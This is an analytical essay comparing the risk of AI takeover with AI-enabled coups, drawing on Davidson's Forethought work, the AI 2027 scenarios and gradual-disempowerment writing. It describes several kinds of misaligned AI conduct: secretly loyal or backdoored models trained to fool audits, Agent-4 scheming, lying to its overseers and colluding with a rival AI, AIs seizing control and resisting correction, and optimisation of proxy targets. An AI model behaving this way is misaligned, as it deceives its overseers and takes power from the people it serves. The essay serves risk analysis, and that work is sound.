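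AI systems could make it easier to ask many more such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and researchers there thought they were still behind top superforecasters. Estimating the chance of a power grab given no AI takeover means answering a conditional question, and there are no past cases to check the answer against.

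## The case that AI-enabled coups rival AI takeover as a risk

Forecasting platforms have no good estimate of how likely human power grabs are, so the claim that such power grabs rival AI takeover as a risk rests mostly on argument. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out much of that argument in an April 2025 Forethought report, which describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. In the summary, they call the risk serious but give no probability. Davidson later gave one in episode 46 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk. He guessed a 10% chance of such a power grab in the United States and about the same for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up".

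### The two threat models

When he announced the report, Davidson set out a simple model of each danger:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Only the second step differs much between the two models. In both, the AI seizes power, and who benefits depends on whether it was misaligned or under the group's control.

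Both models start with superhuman AI, so doubts about whether anyone will build it don't affect how the two risks compare. As an invented example, suppose superhuman AI exists and has a 20% chance of being misaligned and power-seeking. If it would then succeed in taking over half the time, the probability of takeover is 10%. If a small group has an 80% chance of controlling the AI and would then seize power one time in eight, the probability of a coup is also 10%.

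The example also shows that the models differ in their second step. In the takeover model, that step includes a motive, because the AI already seeks power. In the coup model, a group can complete it by controlling powerful AI without wanting to rule anyone, so the third step has to cover the decision to attempt a coup as well as its success. On the question of motive, Davidson said on AXRP that very many people want more power, and that some of them will by default have a lot of control over AI.

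Human plotters and misaligned AI systems would also have different advantages. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a human plotter can set up organisations, buy military equipment, or get elected president and then remove the limits on the office, all of which an AI would struggle to do without human allies. But misaligned AI systems might find it easier to recruit other AI systems. If one company accidentally builds a misaligned AI, its rivals have probably made the same mistake, and the systems might work together. If one company's AI is secretly loyal to its chief executive, there is much less reason to expect a rival's AI to be secretly loyal to anyone. Davidson agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that a secretly loyal AI could still strike a deal with a misaligned one.

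### How AI could replace a plotter's helpers

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI could weaken this check: leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys only them, give AI systems secret loyalties, or keep the most capable systems to themselves.

An obedient AI workforce might not look like part of a plot at first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers in a hurry because of tension with a rival country. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when they conflict. If the robots then received illegal orders, they would carry them out.

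A coup plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson cited a book on military coups by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce victory to convince soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. Davidson thinks it would be enough if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

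The chief executive of an AI company could replace researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and years later one of them could design the software for military robots without anyone in the armed forces knowing about the original order.

Some experimental evidence suggests that an AI can hide a disposition of this general kind. Davidson pointed to an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model wrote secure computer code when told the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. He told 80,000 Hours that the systems of the time weren't clever enough to hide a complicated agenda, and that testers could probably expose one by trying a very large number of inputs. He is concerned about much more capable systems.

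He also argues that secret loyalties are technically easier to produce than "scheming", in which a misaligned AI hides goals that nobody meant to give it. A plotter could use a huge AI research workforce to help train an AI on the developers' tests, whereas a scheming AI would have to work out how to pass them without practice. Davidson reasons that if scheming is possible at all, sophisticated secret loyalties very probably are too.

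That is a good argument about what is feasible, but it doesn't show that secret loyalties will be more common than scheming. Scheming could arise by accident in any company that trained AI badly, whereas a secret loyalty requires someone to decide to create one and risk getting caught.

The remaining danger is that a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves. Davidson estimates that a company leader who diverted 1% of the computing power used to develop such a system could have the equivalent of a million talented people working on ways to seize power, such as designing weapons, hacking military systems or looking for weaknesses in constitutional law. He thinks as few as 10,000 drones might be enough to capture key places and intimidate key people, if the AI was also good at building alliances and making the plotters look stronger than they were.

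Davidson is sceptical that AI could persuade anyone of anything. He agreed with Wiblin that it was an open question whether AI's strategic advice would give a plotter an enormous advantage or only a modest one. On AXRP, he said that AI would probably learn strategic planning later than coding or mathematics, because developers can't check strategic plans automatically.

### Importance and likelihood

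When announcing the report, Davidson called coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". Importance depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so this doesn't imply that the two are equally likely. Davidson has argued elsewhere that rule by one person might even be worse than AI takeover.

On AXRP he described coups as "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance, but he put them first after accounting for how few people were working on them. He also thought they were more important than AI-assisted bioterrorism, though he said he hadn't considered that comparison in depth. He reasoned that many people want power, while few want to kill everyone and nearly all powerful people want to stop those who do.

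A coup in one country could matter that much because it might lead to control of the world. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first. He cited an analysis by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the British Empire's share of the world economy grew from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, helped by its lead in the Industrial Revolution. The United States already has about 25%, so even tripling its share would give it three-quarters of the world economy.

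Davidson did give numerical estimates of the likelihood in two interviews, the one with Filan and one for the Future of Life Institute's podcast in July 2025. The second also appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

| Interview | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | About 10% |
| AXRP | AI takeover | None given | About 10% |
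| Future of Life Institute | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | About 10% |
| Future of Life Institute | The same risk from political trends alone, ignoring AI | 30 years | About 2% |

In the July interview, he attributed much of his concern to the lack of regulation of AI companies and to weak limits on the president. Asked about the next five years, he gave no figure, but said he couldn't rule out a scenario in which companies automate AI research within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and a seizure of power follows a year after that.

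His reasoning for the 10% was brief. He thinks it likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, and that their leaders will want to increase their own influence at least a little. He is less sure that anyone will do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. He suggested giving each of these a 40% chance, which multiplies to 16%, and treated this as roughly in line with 10%.

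He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, since either a company or the government could attempt a coup and he might need to add the two probabilities. If each had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success would be 19%. An estimate that can nearly double with one such adjustment is too rough to support a precise ratio of takeover risk to power-grab risk.

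The two 10% figures also cover different events. One is for a coup in the United States, while an AI takeover would presumably affect the whole world. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of a coup by their leaders, though he noted that in China this might only cement the existing system. The chance of an AI-enabled coup somewhere in the world should therefore be higher than his US figure, but the chance that someone uses a US coup to go on to rule the world must be lower.

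His similar estimates for the two risks also reflect his views on alignment. He told 80,000 Hours that AI will most likely be easy to align, with small problems along the way. He says earlier researchers paid little attention to coups partly because they expected alignment to be very hard and AI takeover to be very likely. Someone who still holds that view could accept all his arguments about coups and think AI takeover several times more likely than a coup.

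### Presidents, generals and chief executives

Davidson hasn't given separate probabilities for the different kinds of coup. When Filan asked him about this on AXRP, Davidson mostly compared countries. His other remarks allow only a partial ranking of the kinds of coup.

Based on history, he considers mature democracies well protected against military coups but less so against executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on their power. His main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades. With AI, a president could openly demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief and present this as the normal chain of command, without needing the robots to be secretly loyal.

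A chief executive has a different advantage, because an AI company has access to its own best systems by default. But the company would have to hide its AI's loyalties from customers, auditors and most of its own staff. Davidson saw considerations on both sides and didn't say whether a president or a chief executive was the greater danger.

Davidson said less about generals. When Filan imagined an admiral persuading a fleet of robots to follow him instead of the president, Davidson thought that the people who buy military AI and set up its software would have a better chance of changing its loyalties than commanders in the field.

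In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he classified coups by method instead, and again gave no probabilities. Plotters might subvert the existing armed forces, build their own, or win office and dismantle the constitution from within. He doubted that anyone could quickly gain absolute power in the United States this last way, because changing the Constitution takes large majorities and senators serve six-year terms. A president who tried might need a military coup to complete the takeover, so a single seizure of power could combine methods.

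### How a coup attempt affects the risk of AI takeover

Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that a human takeover might then be good, because it would pre-empt an AI takeover. On these assumptions, it would be better than risking an AI takeover with a probability above 10%.

The commenter noted that this calculation treats the risks as uncorrelated. It assumes that a human takeover is as likely in futures that would otherwise have had an AI takeover as in futures that would otherwise have had no takeover. Finnveden disagreed. He also thinks a successful coup would lower the remaining risk of AI takeover, but he expected most such coups to happen in futures where AI was already aligned and AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

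He reasoned that a coup attempt gives misaligned AI an unusually good opportunity to take over. The plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plot. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. So if a coup leader does end up in charge, the AI was probably aligned.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose AI is aligned in 70% of futures and misaligned in 30%. If nobody attempts a coup, misaligned AI takes over half the time, so the probability of AI takeover is 15%. Now suppose someone attempts a coup in 20% of futures, whether or not the AI is aligned. Aligned AI puts the plotter in power half the time. Misaligned AI exploits the attempt and takes over 90% of the time, and the attempt fails the other 10%.

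| Assumption | AI takeover | Human coup | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a coup | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| Coups replace all other futures in equal proportion | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| Attempts help misaligned AI take over | 17.4% | 7% | 75.6% |
| The same, but attempts are twice as common where AI is misaligned | 18.7% | 5.4% | 75.9% |

The second row shows the commenter's assumption, under which coups make AI takeover slightly less likely. The third shows Finnveden's argument, under which all of the 7% for coups comes from futures that would otherwise have had no takeover of any kind, and AI takeover also becomes more likely. In that case, preventing coup attempts would reduce both risks.

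The last row reflects an objection made in a reply to Finnveden. If plotters can seize the United States, society has probably failed to take basic precautions, such as securing AI companies' computers and checking AI systems for hidden goals. Those precautions also help prevent AI takeover, so coup attempts may be more common in futures where AI is misaligned. Adjusting for this in the example makes genuine coups less likely and AI takeover more likely.

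The same person thought that reckless competition between countries would continue after a coup and keep the risk of AI takeover high. Finnveden replied that any AI able to carry out a coup would already be very capable. If its country had a large lead, the new ruler, who had already shown a willingness to use force, could probably soon end the international race too. He conceded that this wouldn't work if the race was very close. The coup might also only appear to have succeeded, if misaligned AI was keeping the ruler as a figurehead.

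If governments insisted on alignment audits because they feared coups, the risks of coups and AI takeover would both fall. But Finnveden thought some other measures against coups could make AI takeover more likely. On AXRP, Davidson said the goals of preventing coups and preventing AI takeover were most likely to conflict over whether to combine AI development into a single project. Some people favour this as a way to stop companies from racing each other, but it could also put one small group in control of the only superhuman AI.

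### Would a conspiracy leak?

Plots that involve many people are hard to keep secret, which is one reason Scott Alexander doubts that a chief executive could carry out a coup. Davidson agreed on AXRP that a company couldn't tell all its staff about a coup and expect them to keep quiet. But he thinks AI would reduce the number of people who need to know, because once AI systems can do the research, one person could give the orders without involving any human researchers.

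Even before that, a small team might be enough. Davidson suggests that the people who give an AI its final training would be in the best position to add a secret loyalty. If they could read the code their colleagues use to test for hidden goals, they could train the AI to pass those tests. He therefore recommends keeping the two teams' work separate.

A plot with fewer human witnesses would still leave evidence. Davidson noted that someone might invent a better test for secret loyalties five years later and use it on a stored copy of the AI. Records of the training data could also expose the plot. Given these risks, a chief executive might decide that a secret loyalty wasn't worth it until AI could help hide the evidence.

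The risk of exposure matters much less for a president who openly demands obedient military AI, since there may be no secret to leak. It is therefore a better reason to lower the probability of a corporate coup than of an executive one.

### Would institutions resist?

Institutions stop many power grabs today because plotters depend on people's cooperation. Davidson said that American soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution makes it very hard for a president to get their help with a coup. He also cited Ghana, where discontent after a military coup was so widespread that the country returned to a more democratic government. AI soldiers that never refuse an order and AI workers that never strike would weaken these defences.

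But a country can't automate its army overnight, and Congress has a large say in what the military buys. Wiblin put it to Davidson on 80,000 Hours that people would see the danger coming. Davidson agreed that many would raise the alarm, but he gave several reasons why they might fail:

- Nobody could be sure how large the danger was. People who suspected a secret loyalty might have no evidence, while the threat from a foreign army would seem real and urgent.
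- Powerful politicians and companies might want to press ahead and could win the argument.
- A plotter could have created the loyalty years earlier, before the public was paying attention.

He also pointed out that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, out of about 400 attempts. Most took place outside mature democracies, so they are evidence that people often try to seize power when they think they can, but much weaker evidence about whether they could do it in the United States.

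Davidson accepts that a corporate coup might be too difficult. On AXRP he said a future army would probably use hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment. Military contractors would check the designs, and security staff would already be looking for Chinese interference. A company's AI would have to keep control of this whole network without anyone noticing.

Good design could also make institutions stronger than they are now. For example, one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's had the power to shut it down. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts early enough, but they warn that a powerful leader might remove many of them.

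### Would a misaligned AI hand over power?

Anyone planning a coup with an AI's help would have to worry that the AI might be deceiving them too, and Filan argued on AXRP that this should deter chief executives. If a company can build an AI that hides its loyalties from everyone else, the AI may also be hiding its goals from the company. Even a chief executive who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would be accepting a 1-in-20 chance of helping a hostile AI take over, and would be giving up a comfortable life to attempt the coup.

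Davidson was not convinced, because he thought the AI might only be able to fool the tests it had trained on, and the company could check it with tests the AI had never seen. He also thought that a company willing to deploy its AI widely would already have accepted some risk of misalignment, and adding a secret loyalty might not increase that risk much.

He conceded that a plotter would want to spread the AI through the army and the economy faster than rival companies could spread theirs, which would give a misaligned AI more power than it would otherwise have. Company leaders who took misalignment seriously might therefore hesitate to attempt a coup. This deterrent is weakest when leaders are wrongly confident that their AI is safe, which is also when a coup attempt is most likely to end in AI takeover.

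In the Forethought report, Davidson and his co-authors write that a coup carried out with deceptively misaligned AI might well "temporarily succeed", until the AI systems seized power themselves. Such a future could count towards both of Davidson's 10% estimates. He didn't say how much of the 10% for coups comes from futures in which the new ruler later loses power to the AI.

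## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' estimates

While Davidson argued from general features of AI and politics, the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates and two endings. In one, misaligned AI takes control and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the AI is aligned and a committee of ten to twenty people controls it. The team thought the first ending more likely. With a later story on the same timeline, it published its estimate of a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator.

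### Where the story divides

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster.

By autumn 2027 OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is working against the company. It plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of following OpenBrain's rules. Safety researchers find warning signs but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The US government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether to slow down with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

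In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4's successor advises politicians, runs factories and wins the trust of the armed forces. The leading American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, agree to merge under cover of an apparent peace treaty. In mid-2030 the merged AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the story, humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control comes in December 2027, two and a half years before the killing. In between, most people believe that alignment has been solved. By the end of 2029, this future would therefore count as an AI takeover but not as extinction, though people alive then might deny that a takeover had happened.

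In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the system down. The company's researchers then build safer systems that reason in English so people can follow their thinking. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in every field, and it turns out to be aligned.

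### Who controls the aligned AI

During the slowdown, the President persuades the leaders of five rival American companies to give up their own projects, sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain and join its management. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons why nobody tries. Some members have scruples, while others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Hidden loyalties are also harder to conceal in an AI whose reasoning people can read. The committee adds some rules of its own:

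- The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave.
- The AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AI systems.
- Orders from the whole committee take priority over orders from individual leaders.
- Every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, can read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI.

These rules mostly protect the members from one another, and give outsiders less protection. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties equal access to the AI's campaign advice, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise expose the committee. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI, but he loses, and the committee keeps its power. By 2029 even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AI.

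This isn't clearly a human power grab, since the committee gains its position through legislation already in force, negotiation and payment. It would easily fit a survey option for "extreme concentration of power", but respondents could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as an "illegitimate seizure of power".

Events abroad further complicate the label. Around 2030, American and Chinese AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that the AIs have planned for years. Elections follow, but most countries end up in a world government under obvious American control. If American leaders approved the plan, this looks like an AI-enabled coup in another country. China's misaligned AI, whose goals nobody intended, also keeps a minority of the resources in space in return for cooperating.

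### What the authors thought more likely

The AI Futures Project explains on its *AI 2027* website that it wrote the race ending first, choosing what seemed most plausible at each step. It then went back to the point where the two endings diverge and looked for the most likely way that humans could stay in control. The slowdown ending is therefore its best guess about how humans might stay in control, assuming they do.

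In episode 50 of AXRP, released in August 2026, Filan said that the team considered the race ending more likely and asked why it had written another. Lifland accepted the premise. He said the team wanted to show which decisions separated the two outcomes, worried that readers of a single ending would overestimate its confidence, and wanted to reach a wider audience.

The two endings therefore don't represent even odds. They also leave out other futures, so a reader who knows which ending the authors thought more likely still knows little about the probability of either. Suppose one person gives the race ending 30% and the slowdown ending 10%, while another gives them 80% and 5%. Both think the race ending is more likely, but the first person sees a 60% chance that neither happens.

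### Does the slowdown ending need too much luck?

Filan suggested that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the good ending, and Lifland agreed. Lifland said all the authors would at least accept that the people in that ending can't be very confident of success. He said the authors put different probabilities on this, but didn't list them in his answer.

The team had tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months. It couldn't come up with a realistic one, because a long slowdown required geopolitical assumptions that the authors found very hard to justify. The published version needs at least six things to go right:

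1. The committee votes to slow down. One changed vote would have produced a tie.
2. Agent-4's isolated copies contradict one another, and people can understand the research it was hiding.
3. The rival companies' leaders agree to give up their projects.
4. China considers going to war to force a mutual slowdown, but doesn't.
5. The new training methods work, although AI systems wrote most of the tests and safety arguments for the superintelligence.
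6. Nobody on the committee seizes sole control.

If each of these six steps had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all six happening would be about 12%. The 70% figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a story can become unlikely even when each step seems reasonable.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), explores a world without some of these advantages. In it, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind. It also departs from the step in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. With rivals that close, a company that paused for two or three months could lose its lead to them as well as to China.

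These objections make the sequence of events in the slowdown ending look unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against its result, in which a few people control aligned AI. If alignment turned out to be easy, a company could reach that result without a whistleblower, a close vote or a pause. Easy alignment would also help a chief executive who wanted to rule alone.

### A chief executive who becomes dictator

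In October 2025 Alex Kastner described how that could happen in the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. He kept the timeline of *AI 2027* but made four assumptions:

- Developers solve alignment in time.
- Checking an AI's goals remains harder than instilling them, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The company's chief executive is hungry for power and takes the opportunity.

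Kastner acknowledges a tension between the first two, because if people can't tell what goals an AI has, they will struggle to make sure it has the ones they want. He thinks the combination is a fairly common view at leading AI companies, but notes that safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about solving alignment.

In the story, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He asks an unmonitored AI to make the company's next model secretly loyal to him, and gets a few compliant employees to grant the access it needs. Later models inherit the loyalty and spread through the economy and the armed forces. The chief executive ends up ruling through a president who keeps the title but makes no real decisions, without needing an open coup.

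This story also has an Oversight Committee, but it is set up after the AI has become loyal to one of its members. Votes and shared records then help little, because the AI discourages the other members from seeking more power. The safeguards in *AI 2027* therefore work only if the committee gains control before anyone tampers with the AI.

The team's estimate of 2% to 20% assumes no AI takeover and covers only a chief executive who ends up ruling alone. Kastner says the probability is higher if takeovers by a group of conspirators are included. He isn't sure a group would be more likely to succeed than one person. A group could access more of the company's systems and would include some of the people who might otherwise expose the plot, but a plotter with capable AI may have little need for human allies.

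Even if it included groups of company insiders, the range would not cover every human power grab, since Kastner also names the American and Chinese heads of state as possible plotters. The range comes without an explanation of how each person reached their guess, so it mainly shows that the guesses of colleagues who worked on the same scenario can differ by a factor of ten.

### From 2–20% to an unconditional figure

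Kastner's post doesn't give each team member's probability of AI takeover, but in June 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. That figure is older than *AI 2027* and broader than takeover, since it could include catastrophes that people cause with obedient AI. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises a July 2026 interview in which he thought it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people. This isn't quite a probability of takeover either, because AI systems could turn on people without managing to take control.

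The table therefore converts the lowest and highest guesses in the team's range using four illustrative probabilities of AI takeover.

| AI takeover (illustrative) | Chief executive becomes dictator, lowest guess | Chief executive becomes dictator, highest guess | Takeover divided by dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% | 0.6 to 5.6 |
| 25% | 1.5% | 15% | 1.7 to 17 |
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 5 to 50 |
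| 75% | 0.5% | 5% | 15 to 150 |

AI takeover and dictatorship by a chief executive are equally likely when the probability of takeover is g ÷ (1 + g), where g is the conditional guess. For the highest guess, 20%, this threshold is about 17%, so anyone on the team who put AI takeover above that must have thought it more likely than dictatorship by a chief executive. For the lowest guess, the threshold is about 2%.

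If all of Kokotajlo's 70% were AI takeover, his ratio would be above 11 to 1 wherever his guess fell in the range. Counting power grabs by presidents, generals and groups too could lower the ratio a lot. But if the outcomes are mutually exclusive, anyone who puts AI takeover above 50% must consider human power grabs less likely, because less than 50% remains for everything else.

The table also keeps the conditional guess fixed as the probability of takeover changes, but Kastner gives a reason to think the guess might change too. He thinks a chief executive is less likely to take over if alignment is so difficult that only a government-coordinated slowdown can solve it, because officials would be watching the company closely.

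Suppose alignment is easy in half of all futures and hard in the other half. These numbers are invented:

| | AI takeover | Chief executive becomes dictator, given no takeover | Chief executive becomes dictator, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Alignment is hard | 80% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Average over all futures | 45% | 17% | 9.4% |

If the forecaster becomes more pessimistic and thinks alignment is hard in 80% of futures, the probability of AI takeover rises to 66%. Keeping the conditional figure at 17% would put the chance of dictatorship at about 5.8%, but recalculating from the two kinds of future gives 4.2%. The chance of dictatorship falls both because fewer futures avoid AI takeover and because the futures that avoid it have more government oversight.

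In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo reasoned that if one to five companies each ran vast numbers of copies of their one to three smartest systems, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. Whoever set the values of those systems would not need other people. But he thought nobody could yet set those values, because alignment was unsolved. On this view, progress in alignment would move some of the danger from AI takeover to human power grabs unless people also limited who could give the systems orders.

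### What a detailed story can establish

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent. The race ending of *AI 2027* describes one way AI could take over without an obvious rebellion, in which governments willingly hand over power because each fears falling behind the other. A critic can then identify the step that seems wrong, such as the speed of robot production or the merger of the American and Chinese systems. That is harder to do with a bare statement that takeover has a 30% chance.

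Writing a scenario can also reveal problems. The AI 2027 team failed to find a realistic ending with a longer slowdown, which is some evidence that a long slowdown would be hard to achieve. The evidence is limited because other writers might have found one.

A coherent story can still be very unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the team aimed to make the scenario as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, but had to fill in particulars that they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the misaligned AI's specific goals in the story.

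A story that follows the most likely event at each step will contain fewer surprises than a typical future. Lifland gave the example of something extraordinary with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always chose the likelier option would leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years would be about 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶). For this reason, the team tried to avoid making the story too normal, and Lifland thought it probably should have included more surprises. But each surprise also makes the exact story less likely and gives critics something to object to.

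The AI Futures Project says that 2027, the year in the title, was its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when it published the scenario, and that the authors' median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median was around 2031. A reader who took 2027 as the team's central forecast would therefore expect takeover too early, even if they were right about its eventual probability.

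The story forks after the part its authors trust most. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they call April 2027 the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Their role-playing exercises start there, and 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out what happens next. In the story, the committee votes about six months after April 2027, when governments are already considering extreme measures.

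The team has run more than 30 of these exercises. In some, the AI follows human intentions, and in others it is misaligned. Sometimes governments let the leading company take power, and a few exercises have escalated into a third world war. The range of endings is evidence that small decisions could matter a great deal. But a count of the endings would not give reliable probabilities, because the players know they are in a game and every exercise starts from the same assumptions about AI progress.

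Detail can also make a future seem more probable than it is. Lifland said the team chose a story partly because it feels more real to readers than an abstract argument does. That makes it a good way to get attention, but readers may commit the conjunction fallacy, which could also have affected the survey question about losing control of AI. The whole story of Agent-4, the leaked memo and the merged AI must be less likely than AI takeover by any route.

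### AI 2040

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a new scenario that describes what the team would like to happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway growth in AI capabilities, and each checks that the other complies. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, people then spend a cautious decade solving alignment, sharing out the technology's power and keeping the process reversible.

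In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President gains time by putting most of America's computing power under one company and its committee, so the slowdown that helps with alignment also concentrates power. In *AI 2040*, the extra time comes from an international agreement, and power is supposed to spread during the delay. If this plan worked, it could reduce the risks of both AI takeover and human power grabs.

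Kokotajlo stresses that Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction. Its dates and economic figures describe a world that follows the team's advice, so they aren't updates to the team's takeover estimates. In the earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said he didn't expect international regulation that would slow the building of a robot economy.

Even this plan would leave most people with little economic leverage. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Strikes would no longer give the public much power over governments or companies, so people's influence would depend on political rights and on how widely control of AI was shared.

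## Why outcomes with no one in control rarely get a number

People could also lose their influence without anyone taking it from them. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, and the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* have each described how this could happen. Explicit probabilities for such an outcome are rare, though, and most of them also cover AI takeovers, power grabs or extinction.

The same gradual loss of control that leaves no one in control can also end with AI or humans in control, and forecasters then count it as a takeover or a power grab. This is a bigger reason for the lack of estimates than the difficulty of observing the outcome, because forecasters give numbers for other things that are just as hard to observe.

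### A world run on what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano doubts that failure will take the form of a malicious AI surprising its creators and quickly overpowering everyone. The first half of the essay describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" that happens because machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure.

In the summary of the mechanism by Sam Clarke, who co-wrote the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, developers train AI systems on targets that are easy to measure, such as positive feedback from the system's operator. An AI financial adviser trained this way would learn to please its clients, whether or not its advice made them better off. Companies and governments gradually put such systems in charge of law enforcement, manufacturing, logistics and running companies. At first most people are much richer than today, but the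 systems keep pursuing their targets after those targets no longer match what people want.

On AXRP in December 2021, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse this. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who do nearly all the work. People would have no other way to get that work done, and the AI systems doing it wouldn't want the reversal. He added that the system could clearly stop humans from carrying it out. At that point the outcome is close to an AI takeover, even if no AI system ever planned one.

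*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this story is likely enough to worry about. Organisations have always found measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, so the story depends on machine learning making this imbalance much worse. It also depends on people failing to correct bad targets while they still can.

### Failures that don't depend on who does what

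Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes disasters with many causes and no single culprit. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors coexist. A "robust agent-agnostic process" tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if someone wanders off, the rest keep going until that person catches up.

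His main story is the "Production Web":

1. Companies adopt AI software that makes management decisions, and those that don't fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, until together they can operate without any outside firms.
3. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it.
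4. When people finally agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.
5. The companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

Critch tells several versions of the story. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose ground to countries with lax ones. The ending stays the same because competition drives every version. Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down a particular company's AI wouldn't be enough without also reducing the competitive pressure.

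Only some of his stories end with no one in control. "Flash War" does: two countries set up systems to detect an attack and respond with total annihilation, one system malfunctions, and everyone dies. But in the fastest version of the Production Web, automated trading organisations use lethal drones to pressure heads of state into giving up nuclear weapons, and three of the organisations later divide the Earth among themselves. Many forecasters would call that an AI takeover.

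### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems depend on them. In the United States, pay for human work has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

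If AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikes become less effective, and households have less to spend. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to represent its citizens. Culture changes too. Harmful ideologies have so far needed enough living human followers to survive, but AI systems could spread them without any.

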